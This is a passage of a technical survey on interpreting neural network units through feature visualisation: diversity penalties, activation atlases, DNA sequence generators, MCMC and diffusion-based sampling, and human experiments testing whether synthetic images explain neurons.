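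The article also warns that the pressure to make pictures differ can itself add unrelated details such as eyes. Eyes in one picture of a diverse set therefore don't show that the unit responds to eyes. If a picture without eyes activates the unit strongly, though, the unit doesn't need them. The pressure can also separate images unnaturally. For example, one unit's pictures showed several types of ball but didn't clearly divide footballs from golf or tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues object that nobody knows how different two images should be, or by which measure.

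### Testing whether the variety is learned

Cadena and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their objective adds together the unit's activations for a batch of images, a measure of how natural each image looks, and λ times the smallest distance between any two of the images. They measure this distance using activations in the layer before the unit.

They use the smallest distance because the average can be high even when some images are duplicates. Suppose three of six striped images have a phase of 0° and three have a phase of 180°. The average phase difference across all pairs is 108°, the same as for six images spaced evenly at 60°. The smallest difference is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second.

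For each unit, they repeatedly doubled λ and chose the largest value that kept the average activation above 90 per cent of the maximum. In one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, this at least doubled the smallest distance for every unit and increased it up to a hundredfold for some. They repeated the search on a network with the same design but random weights. Its units allowed much less variety, so neither the penalty nor the network's design explains all the variety in the trained network. With the same method, early layers of ResNet-50 also allowed less variety than those of VGG-19.

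This control addresses the amount of variety, but not whether the unit responds to each visible difference. If a unit's activation is 2q₁ + 3q₂, and the layer before it also contains q₃, the search can increase the distance by changing q₃ without changing the activation. The resulting images show that the unit tolerates different values of q₃, but q₃ isn't a feature that drives it. Removing a feature from an image and measuring the activation again would show whether the feature drives the unit or is only tolerated.

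Some other methods impose variety more directly. One technique in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues activates a second neuron together with the first, so that "bird" with "apron" and "bird" with "candles" give different birds, though the apron is plainly due to the second neuron. Another adds random noise at every step, which makes the search more like the sampling methods in the next section.

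### Starts and activations from data

Multifaceted Feature Visualization starts the search from clusters of real images, which may let it reach facets that it would never reach from noise. This requires no diversity penalty, so nothing forces the finished images to differ. However, traces of the starting image may remain where they don't affect the unit's activation, and no search starts from a facet that is missing from the image collection.

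In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) use data to map a whole layer instead of a single neuron. They run a million photographs through GoogLeNet and record the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position per photograph. They arrange these lists of activations on a plane, with similar lists close together, and divide the plane into a grid. For each cell, they average the lists and synthesise an image that activates the channels in roughly the same proportions as the average. Keeping only the activations that contribute most to one class gives an atlas of that class. The atlas for "snorkel" contains open sea, underwater scenes and coloured masks.

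The differences between cells come from real activations, but the sample limits what the atlas can contain. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough. A random sample of that size contains about 100 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If a facet occurs in 1 per cent of a class's photographs, the sample has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A hundred restarts have the same chance of missing a facet that each restart finds with a probability of 0.01. The position recorded in a photograph may also fall on the background.

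Averaging can also reintroduce blends. If half of a cell's activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which may not correspond to any real image. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen grid can hide important features and the settings of the program that arranges the plane affect the result.

They also tested some of the patterns on photographs. The atlas suggested that one detector responds both to the stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and mouth. Adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the classification changed to the intended class for about two in five photographs. This is better evidence that the network uses a pattern than seeing the pattern in a synthesised image, although they chose the comparisons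 by hand and not every pattern worked.

### Deep exploration networks

Linder, Bogard and colleagues (2019), in *Deep exploration networks for rapid engineering of functional DNA sequences*, train a generator to produce many high-scoring sequences instead of searching for each one separately. The generator converts a list of random numbers, called a seed, into a sequence, and a fixed network predicts how well the sequence works. If training rewards only high predicted scores, the generator can learn to ignore the seed and always produce the same sequence.

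At each training step, the program therefore runs the generator with two seeds and penalises similarity between the results. The similarity measure also compares shifted copies of the results, and the penalty applies only when similarity exceeds a set margin. The penalty's weight is called the repel weight.

They tested the method on polyadenylation signals, which mark where a cell cuts a new RNA molecule and adds a tail. Each generator produced 100,000 sequences:

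| Repel weight | Duplicates (%) | Mean predicted log-odds of use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.5 | 6.06 |
| High | 0 | 8.91 |

The difference in log-odds corresponds to odds about 17 times higher. The penalty improved both the score and the variety, presumably by pushing the generator out of a poor local optimum. In human cells, the odds that a new signal was used were on average 11.6 times those for a signal designed by gradient ascent. Part of that advantage may come from a weak comparison, since each gradient-ascent signal had taken about 2,000 updates, and Linder and Seelig later reported that the older ascent methods had not converged after 20,000.

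The absence of duplicates is weak evidence of multiple facets. A signal with 20 positions where the letter makes no difference allows over a trillion different sequences with the same motifs. Linder and colleagues also measured the entropy of hexamers (six-letter words) in their generators' sequences. It ranged from 9.11 to 10.0 bits out of a possible 12, where 10 bits corresponds to 1,024 equally common hexamers. Irrelevant letters could raise this measure too. When they mapped sequences from a related generator, trained to hit any requested level of use, the sequences formed one continuous cluster with no duplicates. A penalty on shared motifs would test for facets more directly than one on shared letters.

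A strong penalty can also hide a facet. Linder and colleagues warn that if a good region is narrow, sequences may repel each other before any settle there. They suggest starting with a high repel weight to explore and lowering it later. High scores can also reflect the predictor's errors, as with Fast SeqProp. For this reason, *Optimizing 5’UTRs for mRNA-delivered gene editing using deep learning* penalises sequences unlike the training data when it uses these generators to design the stretch of messenger RNA before the protein-coding part.

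### Measuring coverage

*Designing Cell-Type-Specific Promoter Sequences Using Conservative Model-Based Optimization* describes GFlowNets, another family of generators, as trained to cover all the modes, or peaks, of a predictor's distribution. Checking whether a generator covers every peak requires a list of the peaks, and nobody has such a list for a real neuron.

Repeated runs allow a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will find a new facet. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facets found exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 100 runs find one facet 90 times, another 9 times and a third once, the estimate is 1 per cent. It would be 1 per cent even if the neuron had only these three facets and the true chance were zero, so it is imprecise. It also excludes facets that the search cannot reach.

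The estimate also requires a rule for deciding when two images show different facets. Cadena and colleagues averaged pairs of synthesised images pixel by pixel, restored the norm and measured the activation again. The activation stayed fairly high for units that detect shapes but fell substantially for units that detect textures. A fall may suggest two separate peaks but doesn't prove them, because averaging two sets of stripes can cancel the pattern even though gradually sliding one set into the other's position can keep the activation high throughout.

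Coverage is easiest to measure when the experimenter knows the full set of patterns in advance. For the model complex cell, that set is every phase from 0° to 360°, and with a suitable λ the six images were evenly spaced around it. Cadena and colleagues also applied the method to a network trained to predict the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex, and recovered the two known types of cell. They concluded that the cells probably have no other major invariances. This conclusion is weaker than the result for the model cell, because it relies on the network's accuracy and on a few images per cell. Success on one known invariance also doesn't guarantee success on unknown ones.

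For an ordinary neuron, one could set aside some of the real images that activate it strongly and count how many have a synthesised image nearby in the network's representation. This would reveal facets that are common in the data but missing from the synthesised set, though not facets missing from both. The count would also depend on the distance chosen as the cutoff for "nearby".

Any such figure also depends on how strong a response must be to count. In the two-pixel network, the peaks have activations of 10, 4.24 and 2. One image covers every peak that counts if the threshold is 90 per cent of the maximum, but full coverage takes three images if the threshold is 15 per cent.

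## Sampling inputs instead of maximising

A search for the maximum returns one input per run, and how often the runs reach a given facet depends on the search method as well as the neuron. Sampling instead draws inputs from a probability distribution that favours high activations. The samples should include every facet, in proportions set by the distribution's formula rather than by the sizes of basins of attraction. The main difficulty in practice is drawing the samples.

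### The distribution closest to the background

Let q(x) be a background distribution, such as random DNA with a genome's letter frequencies, or natural photographs. Let f(x) be the network's response to input x. We want a distribution p whose average response is a chosen value m, but which otherwise resembles q as closely as possible. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p is from q:

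KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The distribution that minimises it is

p_β(x) = q(x) exp(βf(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the sum of q(x) exp(βf(x)) over all inputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is the number that makes the average response equal m.

To see why, take any distribution p with average response m. Since ln p_β(x) = ln q(x) + βf(x) − ln Z(β), we have

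KL(p‖p_β) = KL(p‖q) − βm + ln Z(β).

The left side cannot be negative, so KL(p‖q) is at least βm − ln Z(β), with equality only if p is p_β. Under p_β, the ratio between the probabilities of two inputs with the same response is the same as in the background distribution.

### The role of β

Suppose a unit has two facets, with activations of 10 and 9, that are equally common in the background. The odds of sampling the first rather than the second are exp(10β)/exp(9β), or exp(β).

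| β | Odds of the stronger facet | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 9.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 9.73 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 9.99 |

With β = 1, a few dozen samples would almost certainly include both facets. With β = 5, they would probably miss the weaker one, although it activates the unit almost as strongly. As β grows without limit, only the maximum remains, as in activation maximisation. If every activation were ten times larger, β would have to be ten times smaller to give the same odds, so values of β for different networks are not comparable.

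A rare facet needs a higher β to appear in the samples. For example, a particular ten-letter motif at a fixed position occurs in about one in a million random DNA sequences. If a unit's activation is 10 with the motif and 0 without it, the motif appears in about 2 per cent of samples at β = 1, half of them at β = 1.39, and nearly all of them at β = 2.

If the background is proportional to exp(−R(x)), a penalised search that maximises f(x) − λR(x), with λ = 1/β, finds the most probable input under p_β. This input can be very unlike a typical sample. In yeast DNA, 38 per cent of the letters are G or C. If 50 positions have no effect on the response, the most probable way to fill them uses only A and T. A sample would have about 19 Gs and Cs there, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 24 billion. A set of samples therefore shows which positions are free to vary, which the most probable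 input alone does not show because it has one letter at each position.

### The Metropolis rule

There are about 6 × 10⁶⁰ DNA sequences of 101 letters, so nobody can compute Z(β) by adding up all of them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the sum by moving through the inputs in small random steps. One step of the Metropolis rule works as follows:

1. Make a random change to the current input x to get a proposal x′. The reverse change must be equally likely.
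2. Compute r = q(x′) exp(βf(x′)) / [q(x) exp(βf(x))]. Z(β) cancels.
3. If r is at least 1, move to x′. Otherwise move with probability r, and if the move fails, count x again.

In the example with two facets, suppose each proposal switches to the other facet. The chain always accepts a move from the weaker facet (9) to the stronger one (10). It accepts the reverse move with probability 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends 2.7 times as long at the stronger facet at β = 1 and 148 times as long at β = 5, which matches the formula.

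The rule doesn't use a gradient, so it works directly on DNA letters and never gives the network a mixture of letters.

### Samples that preserve a chosen input's representation

Finnegan and Song (2017), in *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks*, applied this approach to DNA networks. They did not try to raise the activation of a single unit. They chose an input x₀ and sampled sequences that gave similar activations in the penultimate layer, the last layer before the output. In the formula, f(x) = −d(x), where

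d(x) = √(Σ wᵢ² [Φᵢ(x) − Φᵢ(x₀)]²).

Here Φᵢ is the activation of unit i in that layer, and wᵢ is the weight that connects the unit to the output. With several classes, wᵢ is the difference between the unit's weights for two of them. Units with little effect on the classification therefore contribute little to the distance.

The background distribution draws each letter independently, with the genome's share of G and C. Each chain starts at x₀, and each proposal changes one random position to one of the other three letters. In yeast, if a change from A to G leaves d(x) the same, the chain accepts it with probability 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61, and it always accepts the reverse change.

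Finnegan and Song's first test used the 16 two-letter sequences. A sequence belonged to class 1 if either its first letter was A or T or its second letter was G, but not both. This is the XOR function from the first section. They trained 300 small networks and randomly chose 30 of the 46 that classified all 16 sequences correctly.

Class 1 has two facets. One is the six sequences that start with A or T and don't end in G, and the other is CG and GG. In almost every network, samples for AA stayed mostly within the first facet, and samples for GG stayed within the second. The samples therefore showed the combination of letters that mattered.

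They also scored individual letters in two ways. Saliency scores use the gradient, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and divides the difference in output among the letters. All 30 networks classified every sequence identically, but both kinds of score changed sign between networks, so the same letter in the same sequence counted as evidence for class 1 in one network and against it in another.

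A small example shows how this can happen with gradients. For features a and b that are 0 or 1, both of these functions compute XOR:

- g₁ = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a);
- g₂ = 3s − 4 max(0, s − 0.5), where s = a + b.

At (1,0), the derivative with respect to a is 1 for g₁ and −1 for g₂. The two functions differ only at points between the real inputs, which don't represent DNA letters. This difference doesn't affect the Metropolis chain because it evaluates only real sequences.

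The same example also shows a limit of the sampling method, since whether the facets appear separately depends on how the network represents them in the chosen layer. The hidden units of g₁ have the values (1,0) for one of the two best inputs and (0,1) for the other, so with a large β, samples for one input would rarely include the other. In g₂, both inputs have s = 1 and therefore identical hidden activations, so the samples would mix the two facets.

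### Motifs and nucleosomes

The second network distinguished 101-letter sequences that the protein CTCF binds from shuffled versions of them. Finnegan and Song used β = 400, the smallest value that fixed the letters at the most important positions. At most positions in the samples, the four letters were about equally common, but over a short interval a few letters dominated and spelled out the known CTCF motif or its reverse complement. The letter frequencies at each position have the form of a motif matrix, so standard motif software can use them directly.

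In a broader test, they predicted that the motif lay in the 19-letter window where the frequencies were furthest from equal. They compared this location with the one from two conventional motif programs, which found a motif in 1,652 of 2,500 sequences. All the methods usually located the motif correctly, but sampling placed significantly more motifs within four letters of the conventional location than saliency or DeepLIFT did.

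The third network dealt with a more diffuse pattern. DNA in a cell wraps around protein spools called nucleosomes, and some sequences wrap more easily than others. The network distinguished 201-letter yeast sequences centred on a nucleosome from those centred elsewhere. Finnegan and Song used β = 40, the largest value they tried that still let every position vary.

The letter frequencies often showed G or C favoured every 10 letters, with A or T favoured in between. Averaged over 2,500 inputs, this pattern was stronger in the samples' frequencies than in the saliency or DeepLIFT scores, but the individual samples were not enriched for it. A sample needed suitable letters at only some of the favoured positions to stay close to the chosen input, and different samples used different positions. The averaged frequencies therefore do not show what a typical sequence looks like.

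Sampling can also test a property of the whole sequence, such as the number of Gs and Cs. If this number matters to the network, it should vary less among the samples than in the background. Finnegan and Song defined its importance as

δ = 1/s² − 1/σ²,

where s² is the variance among the samples and σ² is the variance in the background. They counted Gs and Cs in the central 147 letters, for which σ² is 147 × 0.38 × 0.62, or 34.6. If the variance among the samples were 25, δ would be 0.011.

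To judge whether a value of δ was high, they compared it with the values for 300 dummy properties, each of which counted a randomly chosen pair of letters at each position. GC content scored above the 90th percentile of the dummies for about 26 per cent of 1,000 nucleosome sequences, and they concluded that it was a learned feature for those sequences. But about 10 per cent would pass this threshold even if GC content mattered no more than a typical dummy, so the share for which it really matters may be nearer to a sixth than a quarter.

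They also looked for important patterns without specifying them in advance, by finding weighted combinations of positions whose G and C content varied least among the samples. A simple classifier that compared sequences using five such combinations from each example was 76 per cent accurate, against 51 per cent with random combinations. The network had classified all the test sequences correctly, so the result shows that the combinations capture much of what the network uses.

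The main disadvantage of sampling is that it is slow. Interpreting one CTCF sequence took 181 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.64 milliseconds for DeepLIFT and 0.11 milliseconds for saliency. Sampling used 100 chains of 30,000 proposals, so each input required three million evaluations of the network. The extra time may be worthwhile for a few sequences, or where features interact, but the CTCF results alone hardly justify it.

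### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Changing one pixel at a time would take far too long for images. A Langevin sampler changes all the numbers at once, by combining a step up the gradient with random noise:

x ← x + (σ²/2) ∂ln p(x)/∂x + noise,

where the noise for each number has standard deviation σ. With very small steps, the chain's samples follow p. Larger steps introduce an error, which a Metropolis test after each step can correct.

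*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to obtain more varied images than DGN-AM, the authors' earlier method of searching over a generator's code. DGN-AM often produced the same kind of image from different random starting codes. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it nearly always produced a close-up of a single plant against a green background, although photographs of cardoons are much more varied.

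Their target is q(x)P_c(x), where q describes natural images and P_c is the classifier's probability for class c. This is the reweighting formula with f = ln P_c and β = 1. By Bayes' rule, it is also the distribution of natural images of class c, if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Each step is

x ← x + ε₁ ∂ln q(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂ln P_c(x)/∂x + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation ε₃. The first term makes the image look more natural, the second raises the class probability, and the noise encourages variety. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero gives the unrestricted search that produces static.

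The step uses only the gradient of log q, so it doesn't need a formula for q. Nguyen and colleagues estimated this gradient with a denoising autoencoder, a network R trained to remove random noise of variance s² from its input. The gradient is approximately (R(x) − x)/s², because removing noise moves an input towards more probable ones. For example, if the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best denoiser is R(x) = x/(1 + s²). The estimate is then −x/(1 + s²), which is close to the true gradient, −x, when s² is small.

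They compared several versions:

| Version | What the chain changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Poor model of images, slow movement |
| DGN-AM | Generator's code, no learned prior | Same image after many steps |
| PPGN-h | Code, with a separate denoiser | Faster than PPGN-x, but images like DGN-AM's |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code, with the generator as part of the denoiser | Much faster, better images |
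| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | The same, trained without noise | Best images, slightly slower |

The last version produced varied images of cardoons. For a hidden neuron that earlier researchers had called a face detector, it produced images of human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house. Nguyen and colleagues judged speed and variety mostly by eye.

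These images are not strictly samples from the target distribution, because the program omits the Metropolis test and sets the step sizes separately instead of tying them to the noise. For small steps of size ε and noise of standard deviation σ, a Langevin chain samples from its target raised to the power 2ε/σ². In the version with the best images, ε₂ was 1 and ε₃ was 10⁻¹⁷, which gives a power of about 10³⁴ for the classifier's term and makes the process practically pure ascent. Ordinary computer arithmetic would even round away noise this small when adding it to a number near 1.

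The variety must therefore come mainly from something else, probably the learned prior and large steps that keep the code from settling. Nguyen and colleagues found that more noise often made the images worse and did not necessarily make the chain move faster. Their method provides evidence that a neuron has several facets, but the number of images it produces of each facet does not estimate that facet's probability under the formula.

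### EnergyDPS

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) derived the same reweighting formula for images in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Natural images are the background, and f is the activation of a feature from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Their constraint requires the average activation to be at least m, so β is zero if natural images already meet it. Finnegan and Song used the special case in which f is minus the distance from a chosen input.

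Zhou and colleagues compare this soft constraint with a threshold, which keeps only images above a certain activation and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose 90 per cent of images don't activate a feature, 9 per cent activate it at 5, and 1 per cent activate it at 10. A threshold just above 0 gives an average activation of 5.5, as does reweighting with β = 0.48.

| Activation | Background (%) | Threshold (%) | Reweighted (%) |
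|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 29 |
| 5 | 9 | 90 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 39 |
| KL divergence from the background | 0 | 2.30 | 1.51 |

The threshold mostly selects images that activate the feature weakly, while reweighting selects more of the strongest ones and stays closer to the background. This is expected, because reweighting is derived to give the smallest possible divergence from the background for a given average activation. But 29 per cent of the reweighted images don't activate the feature at all, which is a drawback when trying to work out what it detects.

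Reweighting a fixed collection of photographs requires no chain, but at high β a few images get most of the weight. If one photograph has an activation of 15 and 1,000 others have 10, the one photograph gets 13 per cent of the total weight at β = 1 and 96 per cent at β = 2. Zhou and colleagues therefore generate new images with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, their method, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished image and computes the feature's activation on it. It then adds β times the gradient of this activation to the step.

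A noisy image could still develop into many finished images, and exact sampling would need guidance that uses the logarithm of the average of exp(βf) over all of them. EnergyDPS instead computes βf for a single predicted image, which is roughly the average of those images. Suppose the noisy image could become a red or a green pepper, each with an activation of 10, while a blend of the two has an activation of 2. With β = 1, the correct value is 10, but EnergyDPS uses 2. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of exact sampling covers only the ideal guidance. They also depart from the formula by switching the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a preset limit.

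They tested the theory on points in a plane, where they could compute the densities. At the same average score, EnergyDPS samples had a smaller KL divergence from the background than samples from retrieval or penalised optimisation. For the vision network DINOv3, they generated images for 100 randomly chosen features and tuned each method so that its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four real images that activated it most. They measured image quality automatically with QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people, who did not know which method had made the images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept.

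| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

EnergyDPS came first on every measure of quality or clarity at a similar activation, and two AI models also rated its images highest. Its advantage varied greatly between human raters. One gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. DEXTER, which searches for a prompt of real words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on a feature where the other methods reached about 15.

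These results support the claim that EnergyDPS gives clearer pictures, but they do not test whether the pictures for a DINOv3 feature follow the reweighted distribution or include all of the feature's facets. The raters judged how clear a concept was, so a clear picture of the wrong concept would also have scored well.

### When a chain stays in one mode

The proportions in the reweighting formula apply once a chain has visited every mode, or region of high probability, many times. A chain that mixes slowly, meaning that it rarely moves between modes, can stay in one mode for the whole run, just as an optimiser stays on one peak.

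The pepper example from the previous section shows the advantage of sampling and a problem with it. Two matching halves scored 12 and a blend of red and green scored 10, but changing the colour of one matching half first lowered the score to 6. Half the searches from random starts ended in a blend. If every combination of colours is equally likely under the background distribution, a well-mixed chain with β = 1 produces a blend only 12 per cent of the time, and red and green peppers equally often.

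But to leave the red pepper, the chain has to accept a fall of 6, which has probability exp(−6β). This is about 1 in 400 at β = 1 and 1 in 10 trillion at β = 5. At β = 5, even three million proposals would almost certainly produce only red peppers. The samples might still vary in irrelevant details, so a reader could not tell from their variety that a whole facet was missing.

Lowering β makes it easier to cross between modes, but the samples also become more like the background. The ten-letter motif, which needs a β of about 1.4 to appear in half of the samples, shows why this is hard to avoid. If a partial motif has no effect on the activation, a chain that starts without the motif can find it only by chance, which would typically take around a million proposals or more. Once the chain has found the motif, it rarely accepts a change that breaks it.

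Several chains that start from the same input can all stay in the same mode, so their agreement is weak evidence of good mixing. Finnegan and Song started all of their chains for a given input at that input. This matters little if the aim is to study nearby sequences, but their formula covers all sequences of the same length.

Slow mixing may have made the results for the CTCF network easier to read. If the penultimate activations were the same wherever the motif occurred, a well-mixed chain would place the motif at many positions, and the letter frequencies at each position would be close to the background. The clear motifs in the results mean either that the activations depend on the motif's position or that the chains did not move it. To move the motif by changing single letters, a chain would usually have to break it first or build a second copy.

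A common remedy is to run chains at several values of β and randomly swap inputs between them, using a rule that preserves each chain's distribution. At β = 0.5, a chain would accept the fall of 6 in the pepper example about once in 20 proposals. It could therefore reach green peppers, which swaps could then move to the chain at β = 5. Each extra chain requires more network evaluations, which were already the main use of compute.

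Changing a generator's code instead of pixels may also improve mixing, as the comparison of PPGN-x with PPGN-h suggests. But DGN-AM searches over the code and still returned to the same images, so searching there does not guarantee good mixing.

EnergyDPS starts each image from new noise, so it has no long chain that could get stuck, but its approximate guidance can still favour some facets over others. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao et al., 2026) trains an autoencoder whose codes for strongly activating images lie near one centre, then moves a given image's code towards that centre. This is fast and needs no chain or separate search for each image, but it does not sample from the reweighted distribution, and using a single centre for all strongly activating images could merge separate facets.

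Starting chains from very different inputs is a more useful check on mixing. If the chains end with different proportions of the facets, at least some have not run long enough, and the proportions in their combined samples would depend on the starting points. If the proportions agree, they are more credible, although they would still omit any facet that no chain has reached.

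## Tests of whether synthesised inputs explain a neuron

If a preferred input explains a neuron, someone who has studied that input should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to inputs they haven't seen. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses this as the test of understanding a neuron. It is stricter than asking people how clear a picture is, because a clear picture of a dog can mislead people about a neuron that responds to fur.

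### Choosing the more activating photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiment of this kind on units inside a network. They used channels of GoogLeNet and the synthesis method of the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. Each trial had three steps:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The references are either all synthetic or all photographs.
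2. Two new photographs appear, one from the channel's strongest and one from its weakest.
3. The participant chooses the photograph that they think activates the channel more.

Ten people scored 82 per cent with synthetic references, 92 per cent with photographs and close to 50 per cent with no references, which is about what guessing would give. Assuming that people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 84 per cent with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

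In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72 per cent with synthetic references and 91 per cent with photographs in the same display. With a single strongly activating reference, they scored about 64 and 73 per cent. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but people did better with photographs each time. Those who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't. People scored only slightly higher on channels the experimenters had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

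Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. The scores therefore estimate the most that the references can help.

### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthesis claim it can separate features that occur together in photographs, such as dog eyes and dog faces. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim by asking people to predict the effect of a change to an image.

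They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. One copy had the square in the position that gave the lowest activation, and the other had it in the position that gave the highest. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Fifty people took part in each condition.

| Reference images | Accuracy (%) |
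|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Synthetic | 67 |
| Photographs, alone, blurred or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67 |

People can beat chance without references because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible scored about 63 per cent, and participants given any kind of reference scored only about four points higher. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain this small difference, since two of the experimenters did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

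The experiment found no advantage for synthetic images, although they should have had one if they isolated causes in a way that people could use. But the test was imprecise, because a square of fixed size often can't hide an eye without hiding much of the face. Accuracy was also higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

### More networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original task on 767 units from nine networks. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Accuracy with photographs was about 80 per cent for all the networks, and photographs helped more than synthetic images in every comparison. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

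One network had been trained to resist small adversarial changes. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary network with the same design, which suggests that static-like patterns are part of the problem, but photographs were still far more helpful. The synthesis settings may also have affected the results, because researchers had developed most of them for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network but didn't change the other settings.

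They then made the task harder for two networks by asking people about less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. In a set of a million photographs, 10,000 activate the unit more strongly than one at that percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with photographic references and nearly to chance with synthetic ones. Both kinds of reference therefore gave people much less information about moderately strong responses than about the strongest.

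Facets may explain part of the fall. If all the references show dogs and the new photograph shows an ocean, the participant has nothing to match, even though the unit responds to both. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder photographs reflect the same kind of behaviour as the references, because each unit's activations have a single-peaked distribution. But a unit that responds equally strongly to dogs and oceans could also have a single-peaked distribution, so this evidence doesn't rule out several facets.

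### Ratings of newer methods

These experiments tested the 2017 synthesis method, and newer methods give clearer pictures. In a study with 58 people, Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL, which matches the internal activations of real images, with older methods. Participants rated how well pictures matched a class name and how well pictures of hidden units matched the image patches that most activate those units. They also described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The median similarity between people's descriptions and the correct class, measured with a language model, was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

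The descriptions are good evidence that people can recognise what VITAL's class pictures show. The ratings for hidden units are weaker evidence, because VITAL builds its pictures to match patches like the ones participants compared them with. A good match also doesn't show that people learn anything from the picture that they couldn't learn from the patches. VITAL also came first in a multiple-choice test by Görgün and colleagues, but most of their study measured how recognisable pictures are rather than how well people can predict a unit's response.

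### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a check that needs no human judges. A synthetic image for "cat" should activate the units that detect paws, fur and other features of real cats. If it reaches a high cat score by activating different units, it does little to explain how the network recognises cats in photographs.

They applied the check to class outputs of GoogLeNet because the class each unit should detect is known. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images, then rescaled it so that the average was 1 for pairs of photographs from the same class and 0 for pairs from different classes. For example, if these averages were 0.5 and 0.3 before rescaling, a correlation of 0.35 between synthetic images and photographs of the same class would score (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.25.

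The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs. They accept that visualisations may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but the mismatch extended to layers thought to detect parts of objects. This is strong evidence against reading them as typical examples of a class.

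It is weaker evidence against the claim that the pictures isolate what matters. Two photographs of cats may share a sofa or a lawn as well as a cat, and a picture containing only the important features would be less similar to them because it leaves these out. A high score can also be misleading. VITAL would probably score well because it optimises something close to what the check measures. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient.

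### What the extremes of a function can guarantee

Suppose synthesis always found the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations. A user who predicted the midpoint of those two activations for every new input would never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the unit, no way of reading the visualisations guarantees a smaller maximum error. For any unit and any prediction rule, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme inputs and activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

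Three functions of two features illustrate the problem:

| a | b | Like AND | Additive | Like OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed difference | | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

All three functions are lowest at (0,0) and highest at (1,1), so perfect visualisations of them would be identical. At (1,0), however, the first is near its minimum and the third is near its maximum. A single preferred input therefore cannot show whether its features interact, or whether the interaction is positive or negative.

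Knowing that a function is additive is also not enough to predict its output from its maximum and minimum. If a contributes 0.9 and b contributes 0.1, the output at (1,0) is 0.9, and swapping the two contributions makes it 0.1 without moving the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues found that exact prediction is possible if the function is constant or is a straight line in a single input variable. If a user knows a low enough limit on how fast the function can change, they can at least tell whether the outputs for some new inputs are closer to the maximum or the minimum. The outputs of image networks often change too fast for this. For example, a nearly invisible change to an image of a school bus led a network to classify it as an "ostrich".

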